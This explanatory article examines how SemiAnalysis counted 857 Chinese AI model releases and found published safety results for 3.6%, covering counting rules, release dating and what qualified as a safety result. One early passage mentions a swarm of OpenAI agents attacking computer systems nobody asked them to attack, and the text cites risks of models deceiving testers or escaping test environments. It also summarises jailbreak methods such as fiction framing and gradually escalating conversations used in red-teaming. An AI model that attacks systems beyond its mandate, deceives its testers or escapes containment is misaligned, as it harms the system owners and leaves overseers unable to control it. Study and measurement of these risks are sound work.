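# How SemiAnalysis counted 857 Chinese AI model releases and found published safety results for 3.6% of them

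## The report, its nine companies and its headline figures

SemiAnalysis is a California research firm that writes about computer chips, data centres and the economics of artificial intelligence. On 8 October 2026 it published an article on China's AI industry. For the article, it listed the models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021 and searched for published safety test results for each one. It found results for 3.6% of the 857 releases. Reuters reported the figure the next day.

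The firm sells its research to subscribers and usually writes about hardware. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, wrote that American export controls on chips for China were failing. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, examined Huawei's output of AI processors and identified memory chips as the bottleneck. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China. All three posts carry the newsletter's "Paid" label. SemiAnalysis therefore knows Chinese AI mainly through the supply of chips. Searching for safety documents and matching them to models is a different kind of work, so a good record on chips is not much of a reason to trust the count, which has to be judged by its method.

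The October article's web address ends in "beijing will not pace the frontier". The frontier means the most capable models that exist at a given time. The phrase echoes *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) dates the essay to Saturday 12 September. Amodei argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two developments prompted the essay. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

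Amodei proposed three steps, none of which would end the training of new models. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and would have to find ways to verify compliance.

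The last step depends heavily on China, and people disagree about what China is already doing. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, objected at the end of September that the American debate treats China as the difficult final participant, even though it already has an extensive system of AI rules, assessments, filings and technical standards. SemiAnalysis published nine days later and judged China's efforts much less favorably. According to Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a news article on the Russian site SecurityLab, SemiAnalysis concluded that safety policy in China currently governs services that are already running more than the speed at which developers build and release frontier models.

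Both claims can be true, because one is about how many rules exist and the other is about what those rules require. Antipov points to a framework that the Chinese standards committee TC260 published in September 2026. It names some of the gravest risks under discussion, including AI that improves itself, models that deceive their testers and models that escape from isolated test environments. But it sets no binding thresholds for the most powerful models, and these models face no compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities. Meanwhile, a state plan aims to raise the uptake of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

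The count is some evidence of what developers do when no rule of that kind compels them. It is rather indirect evidence about pace, because a company can move quickly or slowly however much it publishes. Anthropic, for example, publishes risk reports, and Amodei included it among the companies whose progress had accelerated. The count also stops at 15 September 2026, three days after the essay appeared, so it can hardly show how Chinese developers responded to the call for a slowdown.

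### The nine developers

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) lists nine companies, four of which are large internet businesses that also build AI. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which created TikTok, makes Doubao. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, makes Hunyuan, and Baidu, which runs a leading Chinese search engine, makes Ernie.

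The other five are younger firms whose main business is AI models. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, became known worldwide in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University and now uses the name Z.ai, makes the GLM series. MiniMax builds language models and video generators, and StepFun makes the Step series. The headline percentage pools releases from all nine companies, so developers that release more models have more influence on it.

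### Releases, families and open weights

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model can turn a question or an image into a useful output. A developer releases a model by letting people outside the company use it in an app, through a paid interface for programmers or as a download. Here, a release means one entry in the SemiAnalysis list.

It is hard to decide which models to count separately, because developers usually release them in families that share a name and generation but differ in size, training stage or date. The charts in *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, include Alibaba's Qwen1.5 Chat in versions with 72 billion and 110 billion weights. They also show DeepSeek's R1 twice, for January and May 2025. The May version is a snapshot, a dated update under the same name.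 The number of models DeepSeek released in the first half of 2025 therefore depends on whether R1 counts as one model or two, and such decisions add up over 857 entries. SemiAnalysis also sorted its entries into products and research models.

Many Chinese releases have open weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* traces the practice to late 2022, when the US restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips in October and OpenAI launched ChatGPT a month later. Chinese laboratories rushed to produce their own models, and many began by building on Meta's open ones. By March 2026 most of them published both weights and source code, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Luong put the number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen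 at more than 100,000 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The SemiAnalysis list covers only the developers' own releases, not these derived models.

The timing of a safety result matters more when a model's weights are open. A company that offers a model only through its own app can add filters later or withdraw the model. Once the weights are on other people's computers, nobody can recall them, and a user with modest skills can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. A test result published months after an open release therefore comes too late to inform the decision to release the weights, which the developer cannot reverse. Outsiders can, though, test an open model thoroughly without asking its developer for permission.

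### The documents and the tests

A major model release often comes with a technical report, a system card or both. A technical report is written for engineers. It describes the model's design and training and gives its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. It may have a section on safety, a sentence or nothing. A system card covers the model's behaviour and risks, including what the developer tested, what went wrong and which safeguards it added. OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish a system card with each major model. SemiAnalysis was looking for safety results, which either kind of document can lack. If a technical report's only statement on safety were that the developer had "aligned the model with human values", readers would have no results to check.

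In one common design for a safety evaluation, testers give a model a set of prompts and record its responses. Specialised AI models then judge which responses violate a written standard. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes this design for its AILuminate test, which grades the model from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each type of hazard. The grades are relative, so a good one means that the model presents no more risk than a reference group of available models, within the range of things tested, and not that it is free of risk.

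Other testers report percentages. The firm Holistic AI, whose scores for a group of 2025 models appear in TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*, measured how often each model gave a safe response. MiniMax's M2 scored above 99%, DeepSeek's v3.2 Exp scored 94%, and a September 2025 snapshot of Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 81%. Holistic AI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. M2 resisted all of them, DeepSeek's model resisted 87% and Kimi K2 resisted 42%. Given the gap between Kimi K2's two scores, a claim that a model was tested for safety conveys little unless the tester names the test and the model version.

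A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduced an index in December that also measures whether a model answers harmless questions. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether models still refuse harmful requests against common jailbreaking techniques.

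Tests like these measure how a model responds to requests, whereas dangerous-capability evaluations measure what it could do, such as give serious help to a person planning a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it may refuse every request about pathogens but still have knowledge that would be dangerous if someone removed the refusals. This possibility matters most for models with open weights. SemiAnalysis accepted both types of result, provided they were for a specific version of a model.

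### The headline figures

The table gives SemiAnalysis's main results for 2021 to 15 September 2026, as China Economic Review and Antipov report them.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|
| All releases in the list | 857 | 100% |
| Published safety result that matches a specific release | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
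| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine releases with a result at launch are among the 31. The 31 and the 813 add up to 844, which leaves 13 releases, or 1.5%, in neither group. Neither news account explains them. Judging by the wording of the categories, their developers had presumably published something about safety that contained no usable result, or a result that SemiAnalysis could not tie to a particular model. Counting all 13 as disclosures would raise the share to only 5.1%.

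All four rows describe what developers or others made public, not what anyone tested. China Economic Review notes that the companies could have run tests privately, and Antipov makes the same point about the 813. Antipov's headline, however, has China throwing out its safety rules to beat Silicon Valley, which a count of publications could not establish. A release among the 813 may have had no safety testing, or its developer may have tested it for weeks and kept the results private or shown them to a regulator under the assessment and filing system that Carr describes. The researchers may also have missed a result published on a web page.

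At least 3.6% of the releases were tested for safety. The true share could be 10% or 90%, because the count includes only tests with published results. The published share still matters a good deal to people outside the companies, because a business choosing a model, or a government wondering whether a rival is keeping to an agreement, cannot weigh a result it has never seen.

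## How the list of 857 releases was drawn up

SemiAnalysis appears to have picked its nine developers by their standing in 2026 and then followed them back to 2021. The selection is fairly conventional. A map of Chinese AI laboratories published in May by youngju.dev (2026), a blog for engineers, lists the same nine plus Huawei, Baichuan and 01.AI. Six of the twelve are established companies: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Huawei. The others, including Baichuan and 01.AI, are the "six tigers", the start-ups that drew the most attention in 2024, of which only about four were still meaningfully active.

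The list includes none of the models that Baichuan and 01.AI released in 2023 and 2024, though those years fall within the period SemiAnalysis covers. It therefore follows the companies that lasted and is an incomplete history of Chinese AI since 2021.

The list also omits several developers that are still active. Huawei makes the Pangu models and Xiaomi the MiMo models. Meituan, best known for food delivery, has released LongCat-2.0, which the newsletter ChinAI describes as the first model with a trillion weights trained entirely on a cluster of Chinese chips. Ant Group, a payments company about one-third owned by Alibaba, makes the Ling models. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 study of published weights, groups Ant with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as a frontier developer. A year earlier, Nathan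 Lambert, an American researcher who follows open models, had named Z.ai, Meituan and Ant as companies that might soon join the leading group (quoted in Willison 2025), but of those three SemiAnalysis included only Z.ai.

The list also omits state-backed laboratories that release models, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Publishing research is a large part of their purpose, so their disclosure habits may differ from those of commercial developers. Stanford HAI found a wide range of actors behind China's open-weight models, and the nine commercial developers on the list don't represent all of them. China Economic Review's headline refers to "Chinese AI firms", which is broader than the group counted.

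### From 2021 to 15 September 2026

The list starts almost two years before ChatGPT's release. DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun were founded in 2023, and MiniMax only at the end of 2021, so entries from the first two years must come mostly from the large internet companies and Zhipu. Publishing safety results with a model was also not yet an established practice anywhere. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which did a lot to establish it, came out in March 2023.

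The list ends 23 days before SemiAnalysis published its article. If it starts in January 2021, it covers about 68 months, and the nine companies together averaged between 12 and 13 releases a month. The pace was presumably much slower at the beginning and much faster at the end, since three of the nine had nothing to release until 2023.

### Finding the releases and removing duplicates

Antipov and China Economic Review give the companies, the dates and the main totals. Neither describes where SemiAnalysis looked for releases or how it dealt with duplicates, though both steps can be difficult.

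Open models are easy to find because Hugging Face shows what each developer has uploaded and when. Closed models can be harder to find, since the only record of one may be an entry in a cloud service's price list that is removed when the company retires the model. A list compiled in 2026 will probably include most of the open models from 2023 but miss some of the closed ones. If SemiAnalysis missed some, the real number of releases is above 857, and few of the missing ones probably had published safety results.

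Duplicates arise because developers distribute the same model in several places and forms. Alibaba puts its open models on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, its own model-sharing site. It often adds compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely so the model fits on a cheaper computer. Most people would treat a compressed copy as the same model, although compression can change its behaviour slightly.

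The opposite problem occurs when one name covers several models. For a long time, programmers who paid to use DeepSeek's main chat model requested it as "deepseek-chat", and DeepSeek replaced the model behind that name several times. A researcher counting names in the price list would find one release where the update notes list several.

### What counts as one model

Alibaba's total in the SemiAnalysis list includes every size and snapshot of Qwen, so one model family can add several entries. For example, Alibaba announced the Qwen3 family at the end of April 2025 with eight downloadable models. Six have between 0.6 billion and 32 billion weights and use all of them at once. The other two, with 30 billion and 235 billion weights, use only a fraction at a time, which reduces the computation needed to run them.

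Alibaba also released a base model for six of the eight. A base model has completed only the first and longest stage of training, before the developer teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. In July and August 2025, Alibaba released six dated versions, two each for the models with 4, 30 and 235 billion weights.

| How one might count the main Qwen3 text models | Entries |
|---|---|
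| The family as a whole | 1 |
| Each size | 8 |
| Each size and each later dated version | 14 |
| Each size, each dated version and each base model | 20 |

These totals leave out the compressed copies and the specialised Qwen3 models for programming, images, speech and search. The models in the table would make up at least 14 entries under the rule that every size and snapshot counts. It is unclear whether SemiAnalysis listed the base models separately.

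The six dated versions exist because Alibaba changed how it packaged the models. Each April model could either answer at once or reason at length first, and the user chose which. In the summer Alibaba split these functions into separate models, an "Instruct" version that answers directly and a "Thinking" version that reasons first. Those three sizes went from three entries to nine, though users could do roughly the same things as before.

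Moonshot names its models differently. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 in one size, with a trillion weights, and followed it with a snapshot in September and a reasoning version, K2 Thinking, in November. *Kimi K2.5* (Willison, 2026) describes the next version, from January 2026, which Moonshot made by training K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens, or small pieces, of text and images. Unlike the earlier models, K2.5 could read pictures, and it could divide a job among a swarm of software agents. K2.6 came out in April. The list therefore has five entries from nine months for what is in some sense one model that Moonshot kept training.

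There is a good argument for counting all five. Further training can weaken a model's refusals or give it abilities that its predecessor lacked, and a safety test of K2, which handled only text, could not have shown how K2.5 responds to a dangerous request hidden in a picture. The argument is weaker for the eight sizes of Qwen3 that Alibaba developed together and announced on one day, because a developer might reasonably test the largest and assume the smaller ones are less capable. But small models can also be easier to talk into a harmful answer, so results for the largest would not show whether the other seven are safe.

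Counting announcements instead would not remove the difficulty. In April 2025 a single announcement covered eight sizes. A year later Alibaba released one size, Qwen 3.6-27B, by itself. White's *Eight Days in China* lists it among five major open releases around the time of a trip to Chinese laboratories that month. If announcements were counted, this one model would count the same as all eight from 2025.

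### Releases per developer

The unit of counting has its largest effect on the totals for individual companies.

| Developer | Releases | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 238 | 27.8% |
| Tencent | 133 | 15.5% |
| ByteDance | 120 | 14.0% |
| Baidu | 49 | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun together | 317 | 37.0% |

Alibaba has almost five times as many releases as Baidu, but this does not mean it did five times as much work. The rule requires 14 entries for Qwen3 models, which is more than a quarter of Baidu's total of 49 for the whole period. Baidu also sometimes releases many variants at once. It published ten variants of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, and if each has its own entry, that announcement accounts for about a fifth of Baidu's total.

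The five start-ups average 63 releases each, more than Baidu, although three of them are only about three years old. Their individual counts may vary widely, but neither news account breaks down the total of 317 by company. A company like Moonshot, which improves one large model step by step, should have far fewer entries than one that also makes image, video and speech models in several sizes.

If Alibaba published a safety result for one more Qwen size, the 3.6% figure would rise as much as if Moonshot published one for its flagship, even if far more people used the flagship.

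Other lists of Chinese models use much larger units. The table on youngju.dev lists only each company's flagship, its best current model, however many sizes the company offers. The Unemployment Labs table has ten models from four companies, chosen as examples from before and after Chinese developers gained access to a newer generation of Nvidia chips. Lists like these suit readers interested in the most capable systems, but they omit the small models that people can run on a laptop, which SemiAnalysis counts in full.

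### Product models and research models

SemiAnalysis classed 741 releases (86.5%) as product models and 116 (13.5%) as research models. The news accounts do not include the rule it used to separate them. A natural rule would be that a product model is for people to use, through an app, a paid interface or a download, while a research model mainly demonstrates a method that its makers describe in a paper.

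Such a rule would work well for the clearest cases. The chat model behind Doubao and a video generator that MiniMax charges for are products. A small model that a team trains to test an idea about memory, and that nobody outside the field runs, is research. But Chinese developers often publish a paper, the code and the weights together, and then sell access to the same model through their cloud service. Alibaba has done this with CosyVoice, a speech generator, which would count as both research and a product because it was released like research but customers use it as a product.

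Alibaba's M6, from March 2021, is even harder to classify. Meta-Guide's *China's Hundred Model War and the Race That Reshaped Global AI* calls it a research milestone. DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, built it to work with text and images together. It was not a chatbot, but Alibaba used it in its online shopping business to write product descriptions and help with design. Alibaba also enlarged M6 from 10 billion weights to an announced 10 trillion by November 2021. It is unclear how many entries M6 should have, and whether a model counts as released if the company announces it but does not let outsiders use it.

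Base models raise a similar problem. They are of little use to ordinary people because they continue a text rather than answer questions, but companies download them to build their own products. Embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find similar passages, are plainly commercial. But they don't write text, so they can't give harmful answers or refuse requests. If the 741 product models include many embedding models, the usual safety tests make little sense for part of the list.

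Excluding research models, for which few people expect a system card, would raise the share of releases with published safety results from 3.6% to 4.2% at most. The share would reach 4.2% only if all 31 published results belonged to product models.

SemiAnalysis must also have marked which releases were reasoning models, because it reports a separate figure for them. Antipov describes these models as the most noticeable gap, with no published safety results for 93% of them. Across the whole list, SemiAnalysis found no matching results for 96.4% of releases, so reasoning models did slightly better than average. The gap may still matter more for them, since they are among the most capable models. The 93% figure depends on how SemiAnalysis classified models like the first Qwen3 releases, which reason only when the user asks them to.

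### Dating a model by its first appearance

SemiAnalysis dated each release by the model's first public appearance. A developer may describe a model in a paper, let people try a preview, list it among the models programmers can pay to use, and upload its weights, sometimes months apart. The earliest of these dates determines whether the model falls inside the window and whether its safety result came in time for the launch.

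Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported at the time that the company planned to release the weights but had not yet done so. They were public by 12 November, when Unemployment Labs published its analysis of them. Dated by first appearance, K3 is a July release. For someone worried about misuse, the upload date is arguably more important, because Moonshot cannot reverse the upload. In the SemiAnalysis list, a safety result published after the launch but before the upload would count as late.

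Previews cause more trouble, because it is often unclear whether a preview and the finished release are the same model. DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview on its website in November 2024 and released R1 two months later. If SemiAnalysis gave the preview its own entry, R1 dates from January 2025. If it treated the preview as the first appearance of R1, R1 dates from November 2024, and anything DeepSeek published with the finished model counts as two months late.

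Developers do not always announce a preview. Observatory Agent Phenomenology, an online digest of AI news, reported that a model called "V4 Lite" appeared on DeepSeek's website on 9 March 2026 and that DeepSeek neither announced it nor confirmed any details. The digest is a weak source for this, but if it is right, someone had to decide whether V4 Lite was a release, an early look at one of the V4 models that DeepSeek released later that spring, or a test that should not count.

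The dates in models' names do not settle such questions either. All six of the later Qwen3 versions are labeled 2507, for July 2025, but Alibaba released the two smallest in August.

Other trackers use a later date. Artificial Analysis' *State of China* (2025) dates a model by its first public launch, which would normally exclude an unannounced test on a website. The two rules give the same date for Kimi K3, but they differ when a model appears before its official launch. The SemiAnalysis rule is then stricter, because a developer cannot make a late safety result appear on time by delaying the announcement. It also disadvantages a company that lets the public try an unfinished model and publishes its safety tests with the final one. The rule can also help a developer. If the first trace of a model is a paper that contains safety results, those results count as on time, even if nobody can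 use the model for months.

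## What counted as a published safety result

SemiAnalysis counted a release as having a safety result only if its developer had published a finding about that particular model on at least one of six subjects. The finding had to be quantitative, such as a percentage of harmful responses, or at least substantive. A developer's statement that it had "safety-trained" a model did not qualify.

"Substantive" is the vaguest word in this rule. If a developer wrote that its testers obtained working instructions for a fraud after rephrasing a request twice, that would presumably qualify. It contains no score, but it is more informative than many percentages. A statement like "Our testers found no serious problems" presumably would not qualify. SemiAnalysis had to decide the cases in between, and neither news account gives an example of one.

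### The six subjects

| Subject | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|
| Harmful output | The share of a model's responses to questions about fraud that would help someone commit it |
| Jailbreak resistance | The share of harmful requests that a model still turns down when the user disguises them as fiction |
| Toxicity | A score for how insulting or hateful a model's continuation of an unfinished sentence is |
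| Privacy | How often a model gives out a private person's home address on request |
| Refusals | The share of harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process, that a model wrongly declines |
| Dangerous capabilities | The share of a set of hacking exercises that a model completes |

Antipov names five of these and omits toxicity, perhaps because it is so close to harmful output. The subjects overlap. For example, a test that uses disguised requests for private information measures privacy, jailbreak resistance and refusals at once. The overlap hardly affects the count, since a developer needed a finding on only one subject. That rule also means a release with a single toxicity score counts the same as one with a long system card.

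A toxicity score in one language would be enough to satisfy the rule, although a developer's English score is weak evidence about how the model writes in Chinese. *RealToxicityPrompts* is a widely used collection of English sentence openings for testing whether a model continues them offensively. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) uses a translated version called RTP-LX and counts only continuations in the same language as the prompt. If a model responds in English to a Korean prompt, its response doesn't show how toxic it is in Korean.

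A published refusal rate may overstate how cautious a downloaded model is if the developer measured it through its own service. Refusals can come from the model itself or from a filter in the paid interface around it, and someone who downloads the weights gets only the model's own refusals. Artificial Analysis looks at the two separately in its safety index. The rule, as the news accounts describe it, does not require developers to say whether they measured the model alone or with a filter.

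A published result also counts regardless of how good it is, so a developer would get the same credit for a terrible jailbreak score as for an excellent one. This is sensible in a count of disclosure, but it means that the 31 releases with results are not necessarily the 31 safest.

### The four outcomes

SemiAnalysis put every release into one of four groups.

| Outcome | Releases |
|---|---|
| A published safety result that matches the release | 31 |
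| A claim that the developer evaluated the model, without figures | 10 |
| An evaluation mentioned only in press or investor accounts | 3 |
| Nothing found | 813 |
| Total | 857 |

The groups add up to the full list, and the two small ones account for the 13 releases that the news reports leave unexplained. Including those 13, 826 releases had no qualifying result. Antipov puts the number of releases without public test results at 813, which is slightly too low. China Economic Review says that researchers found "no safety disclosure" for the 813, which fits the categories better.

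For the group of ten, readers have only the developer's word that it tested the model. The group of three is odder, because someone told journalists or shareholders about an evaluation that isn't in the model's own documents. An engineer choosing a model is unlikely to look for safety information in an investor presentation. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all have shareholders to reassure, but neither news account names the companies behind the three releases.

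It is a little surprising that the group of ten is so small, since claiming to have tested a model takes no effort and one might expect dozens of vague claims for every real result. Perhaps Chinese developers seldom see a need to make such claims, or perhaps SemiAnalysis missed some, because a single sentence in a long technical report is much easier to overlook than a table of scores. Counting any missed claims would move releases out of the 813 without adding any to the 31.

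"Nothing found" can also include models whose developers wrote about safety. If a report describes training a model to refuse harmful requests but never mentions testing it, the release has no result, no claim of evaluation and no press account, so it counts as "nothing found".

### Matching a result to one release

To match a safety result to a release, a researcher has to find the document that reports it, work out which model the developer tested, and link that model to one entry in the list. The document could be a technical report, a system card, a blog post or the model's Hugging Face page. The tested model's exact name often appears only in the heading of a results table, because the surrounding text uses the name of the whole family. The entry must match the tested model's size, training stage and date.

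Alibaba's Qwen2 family, released in June 2024, shows a problem with this procedure. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) describes models in five sizes, with 0.5, 1.5, 7, 57 and 72 billion weights. Alibaba released each size as a base model and as an "Instruct" model trained to follow instructions.

The report has a short section on safety. The team collected prompts that tend to get past models' safeguards, covering illegal behaviour, fraud, pornography and privacy, and tested models in several languages. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

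| Topic | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.87 |
| Fraud | 2.41 | 3.40 | 8.49 |
| Pornography | 22.91 | 23.63 | 33.82 |
| Privacy | 2.47 | 3.37 | 15.03 |

Alibaba's model did much better than Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. Its lead over GPT-4 was less than one percentage point on every topic, and the safety section doesn't give the number of prompts, so the lead may be chance. The section also doesn't break the results down by language. More than a fifth of the responses about pornography were harmful, partly because even people find it hard to decide what belongs in that category, according to Yang and colleagues.

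The table has limits, but it easily satisfies the rule for Qwen2-72B-Instruct. The team reported safety results only for this model, the largest of the five, so the other four Instruct models have no match under strict matching. The team also wrote that the later stages of training make the models "helpful, honest, and harmless", and that it generated training examples about safety. These statements apply to every Instruct model in the family, but SemiAnalysis rejected statements of this kind.

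The five models are less alike than their names suggest, so a result for one may not be a fair guide to the others. All five went through the same two kinds of later training, one based on example answers and one on people's preferences between answers, but their earlier training differed. Alibaba trained the smallest on 12 trillion tokens and the models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 7 trillion. It built the 57-billion-parameter model by copying parts of the 7-billion-parameter one, resetting half of the weights in the copied parts to random values and training the result on another 4.5 trillion tokens.

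The models also differ in how well they follow instructions. IFEval, another test in the report, measures how often a model obeys instructions that a computer can check, such as a length limit. On its strictest measure, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 77.6%, the 7-billion-parameter model 54.7% and the smallest 20.0%. IFEval is not a safety test, but models learn both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests in the later stages of training. If the smallest model learned so much less about following instructions, it would be rash to assume that it learned to refuse as well as the larger ones. Alibaba intended the two smallest models for phones, earphones and smart glasses, where they may run without any of the filters that a cloud service can add.

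So SemiAnalysis had good reason not to give the siblings credit. The team tested all five sizes on mathematics and programming, and running the safety prompts on the smaller ones would have taken little extra work. But strict matching also discards information. A business that wants to use the 7 billion model is better off knowing how its larger sibling performed than knowing nothing, and none of the four outcomes covers this case. A fifth group, for releases whose developer had published a result for a sibling, would have distinguished them from releases by developers that had published nothing. The news accounts don't include the number of the 813 releases that would belong in it.

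### Applying the rule to other models

Neither news account lists the 31 matched releases. The classifications below are therefore inferences from the rule, and SemiAnalysis may have counted these models differently.

#### GLM-130B

*GLM-130B* (2022) describes a language model with 130 billion weights, built by researchers from Tsinghua University and Zhipu before ChatGPT existed. They tested it for bias with CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. The pairs cover nine kinds of bias, including race, age and disability. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the stereotyped sentence as more likely, so the ideal score is 50.

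GLM-130B showed less bias than OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B on almost every kind of stereotype, though not on religion or nationality. The researchers suspected that training on both Chinese and English text had helped. They noted that the stereotypes came mainly from an American list, and that their model might have specifically Chinese biases that no test yet covered.

Bias is not one of the six subjects, so this result would count only under a lenient reading that treats it as harmful output. The paper should qualify anyway, because it also reports a toxicity test, which gives a quantitative finding about a named model on a listed subject. The researchers had GLM-130B continue openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* and found its continuations less toxic than GPT-3's. It is still unclear whether a model built jointly with a university belongs in the list as a Zhipu release.

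#### DeepSeek-V3

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) contains a column headed "Safety" that a quick search would find. The column comes from RewardBench, which tests how well a model judges other models' answers. Each item has a prompt and two responses, and the model must pick the better one. In the safety items, the better response is a refusal if the request is dangerous and a proper answer if it only sounds dangerous. V3 chose correctly 87.0% of the time, and 89.5% when the researchers used the majority vote from six attempts.

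DeepSeek included the benchmark to show that V3 could grade answers, which is useful in training. The score therefore measures whether V3 can recognise a safe response. A model can do this well and still write a dangerous response when a user asks for one, so on a strict reading the score does not count as a safety result. But it is a quantitative result for a named model and it concerns refusals, so a reader working quickly through hundreds of documents could reasonably have accepted it.

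#### Kimi K2

Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) is a much clearer case. The report has a section on red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Moonshot used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates hostile prompts, to test for harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security. It delivered the prompts in five ways. The simplest was a plain request, and one of the hardest was a conversation that begins innocently and gradually escalates. K2 responded acceptably to about 98% of the plain prompts for harmful content, but only about 65% of those in escalating conversations.

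These figures cover several of the six subjects and clearly qualify. They are for the July 2025 Instruct version, so they don't count for the September snapshot or K2 Thinking.

Moonshot also ran the same attacks on Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model and two of DeepSeek's models, including R1, so its report contains safety results for releases by three of the nine companies. If a model's own developer has to publish the result, only K2 counts. China Economic Review's summary mentions only a published result that researchers could match to a specific model. By that wording, all four models would count, but a short news summary may have left out a requirement about who published the result.

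#### Qwen3Guard

In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a filter that flags harmful user prompts and harmful responses from other models. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) contains many safety scores. Most are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful text a filter catches with the share of flagged text that is actually harmful. On Chinese prompts, one version averaged 80.8 out of 100, compared with 68.4 for the best of seven competing filters. On Chinese responses, the figures were 84.9 and 63.0.

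These scores measure how well Qwen3Guard works as a filter, not whether it behaves harmfully itself. The report uses RTP-LX, a collection of prompts that other researchers use to measure how toxic a model's writing is, but Qwen3Guard only has to label the prompts. A search for the names of well-known safety benchmarks would therefore find this report whether or not it contained a qualifying result.

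The F1 scores shouldn't count, even though it sounds perverse to say that Alibaba published no safety result for a model whose only purpose is safety. Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes and two designs, so if SemiAnalysis listed each version separately, accepting the F1 scores could have added as many as six matches to the total of 31.

The project also produced an ordinary safety result, because Alibaba used the filter to train a safer version of its small Qwen3-4B model and compared its responses with the original's. A researcher who dismissed the report as only about a filter would have missed this result.

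#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, more than five weeks after the list ends, so it cannot be one of the 857, though it would have been a good test of the rule on dangerous capabilities. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

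The 81% would qualify because it is a published figure for a named model on a listed subject. It is not very reassuring, since the new model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, but the rule includes unfavorable results too. The 90.5% would not match any release, because it describes the model without the precaution, a version Moonshot did not release. The predecessor's 33% could be added as a late result for an older release in a future edition of the count.

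K3.1 Pro also raises the question of whether similar scores in many earlier releases should count as safety results. Developers like to publish scores on difficult technical tests, and they can use a high score on a hacking test to promote a model as easily as to warn about it. Moonshot presented its 81% as part of an effort to limit misuse. If it had listed the score in a table of achievements alongside mathematics and programming, the model would be just as dangerous and readers would know just as much about it. The rule as described gives no reason to treat the two presentations differently. In practice, SemiAnalysis seems to have accepted few results of this type. Antipov reports tests for cyberattack or biological capabilities in only three of the nine documents available at launch, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 coming closest to a proper assessment.

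### Who read the documents

The news accounts do not say who at SemiAnalysis classified the releases, how many people took part or whether they used AI to search. They do not mention a second reader or a public copy of the data. They also do not say which languages the search covered, which matters a good deal for Chinese companies.

The technical reports discussed above are all in English because they were meant for researchers around the world. A company that sells a chatbot mainly inside China has less reason to write in English, and may announce a new version only on its Chinese website or on WeChat. Searching in Chinese is also difficult because *anquan* means both safety and security, so a page with that word in its title may be about protecting customers' data. If SemiAnalysis searched mainly in English, it probably missed fewer safety results for open models from Alibaba and Moonshot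 than for the domestic products of Baidu or ByteDance.

A second reader would have been useful for borderline cases like DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3Guard. Studies that depend on this kind of judgement commonly have two people classify the same items separately and then compare their answers. The overall agreement rate would be misleading here because nearly all the answers are "no". Two people who each said "yes" to a random 3.6% of releases would still agree on about 93% of the list. It would be more useful to measure how often the two readers agreed on the "yes" cases, where five disputes would affect almost a sixth of the releases counted as having published safety results.

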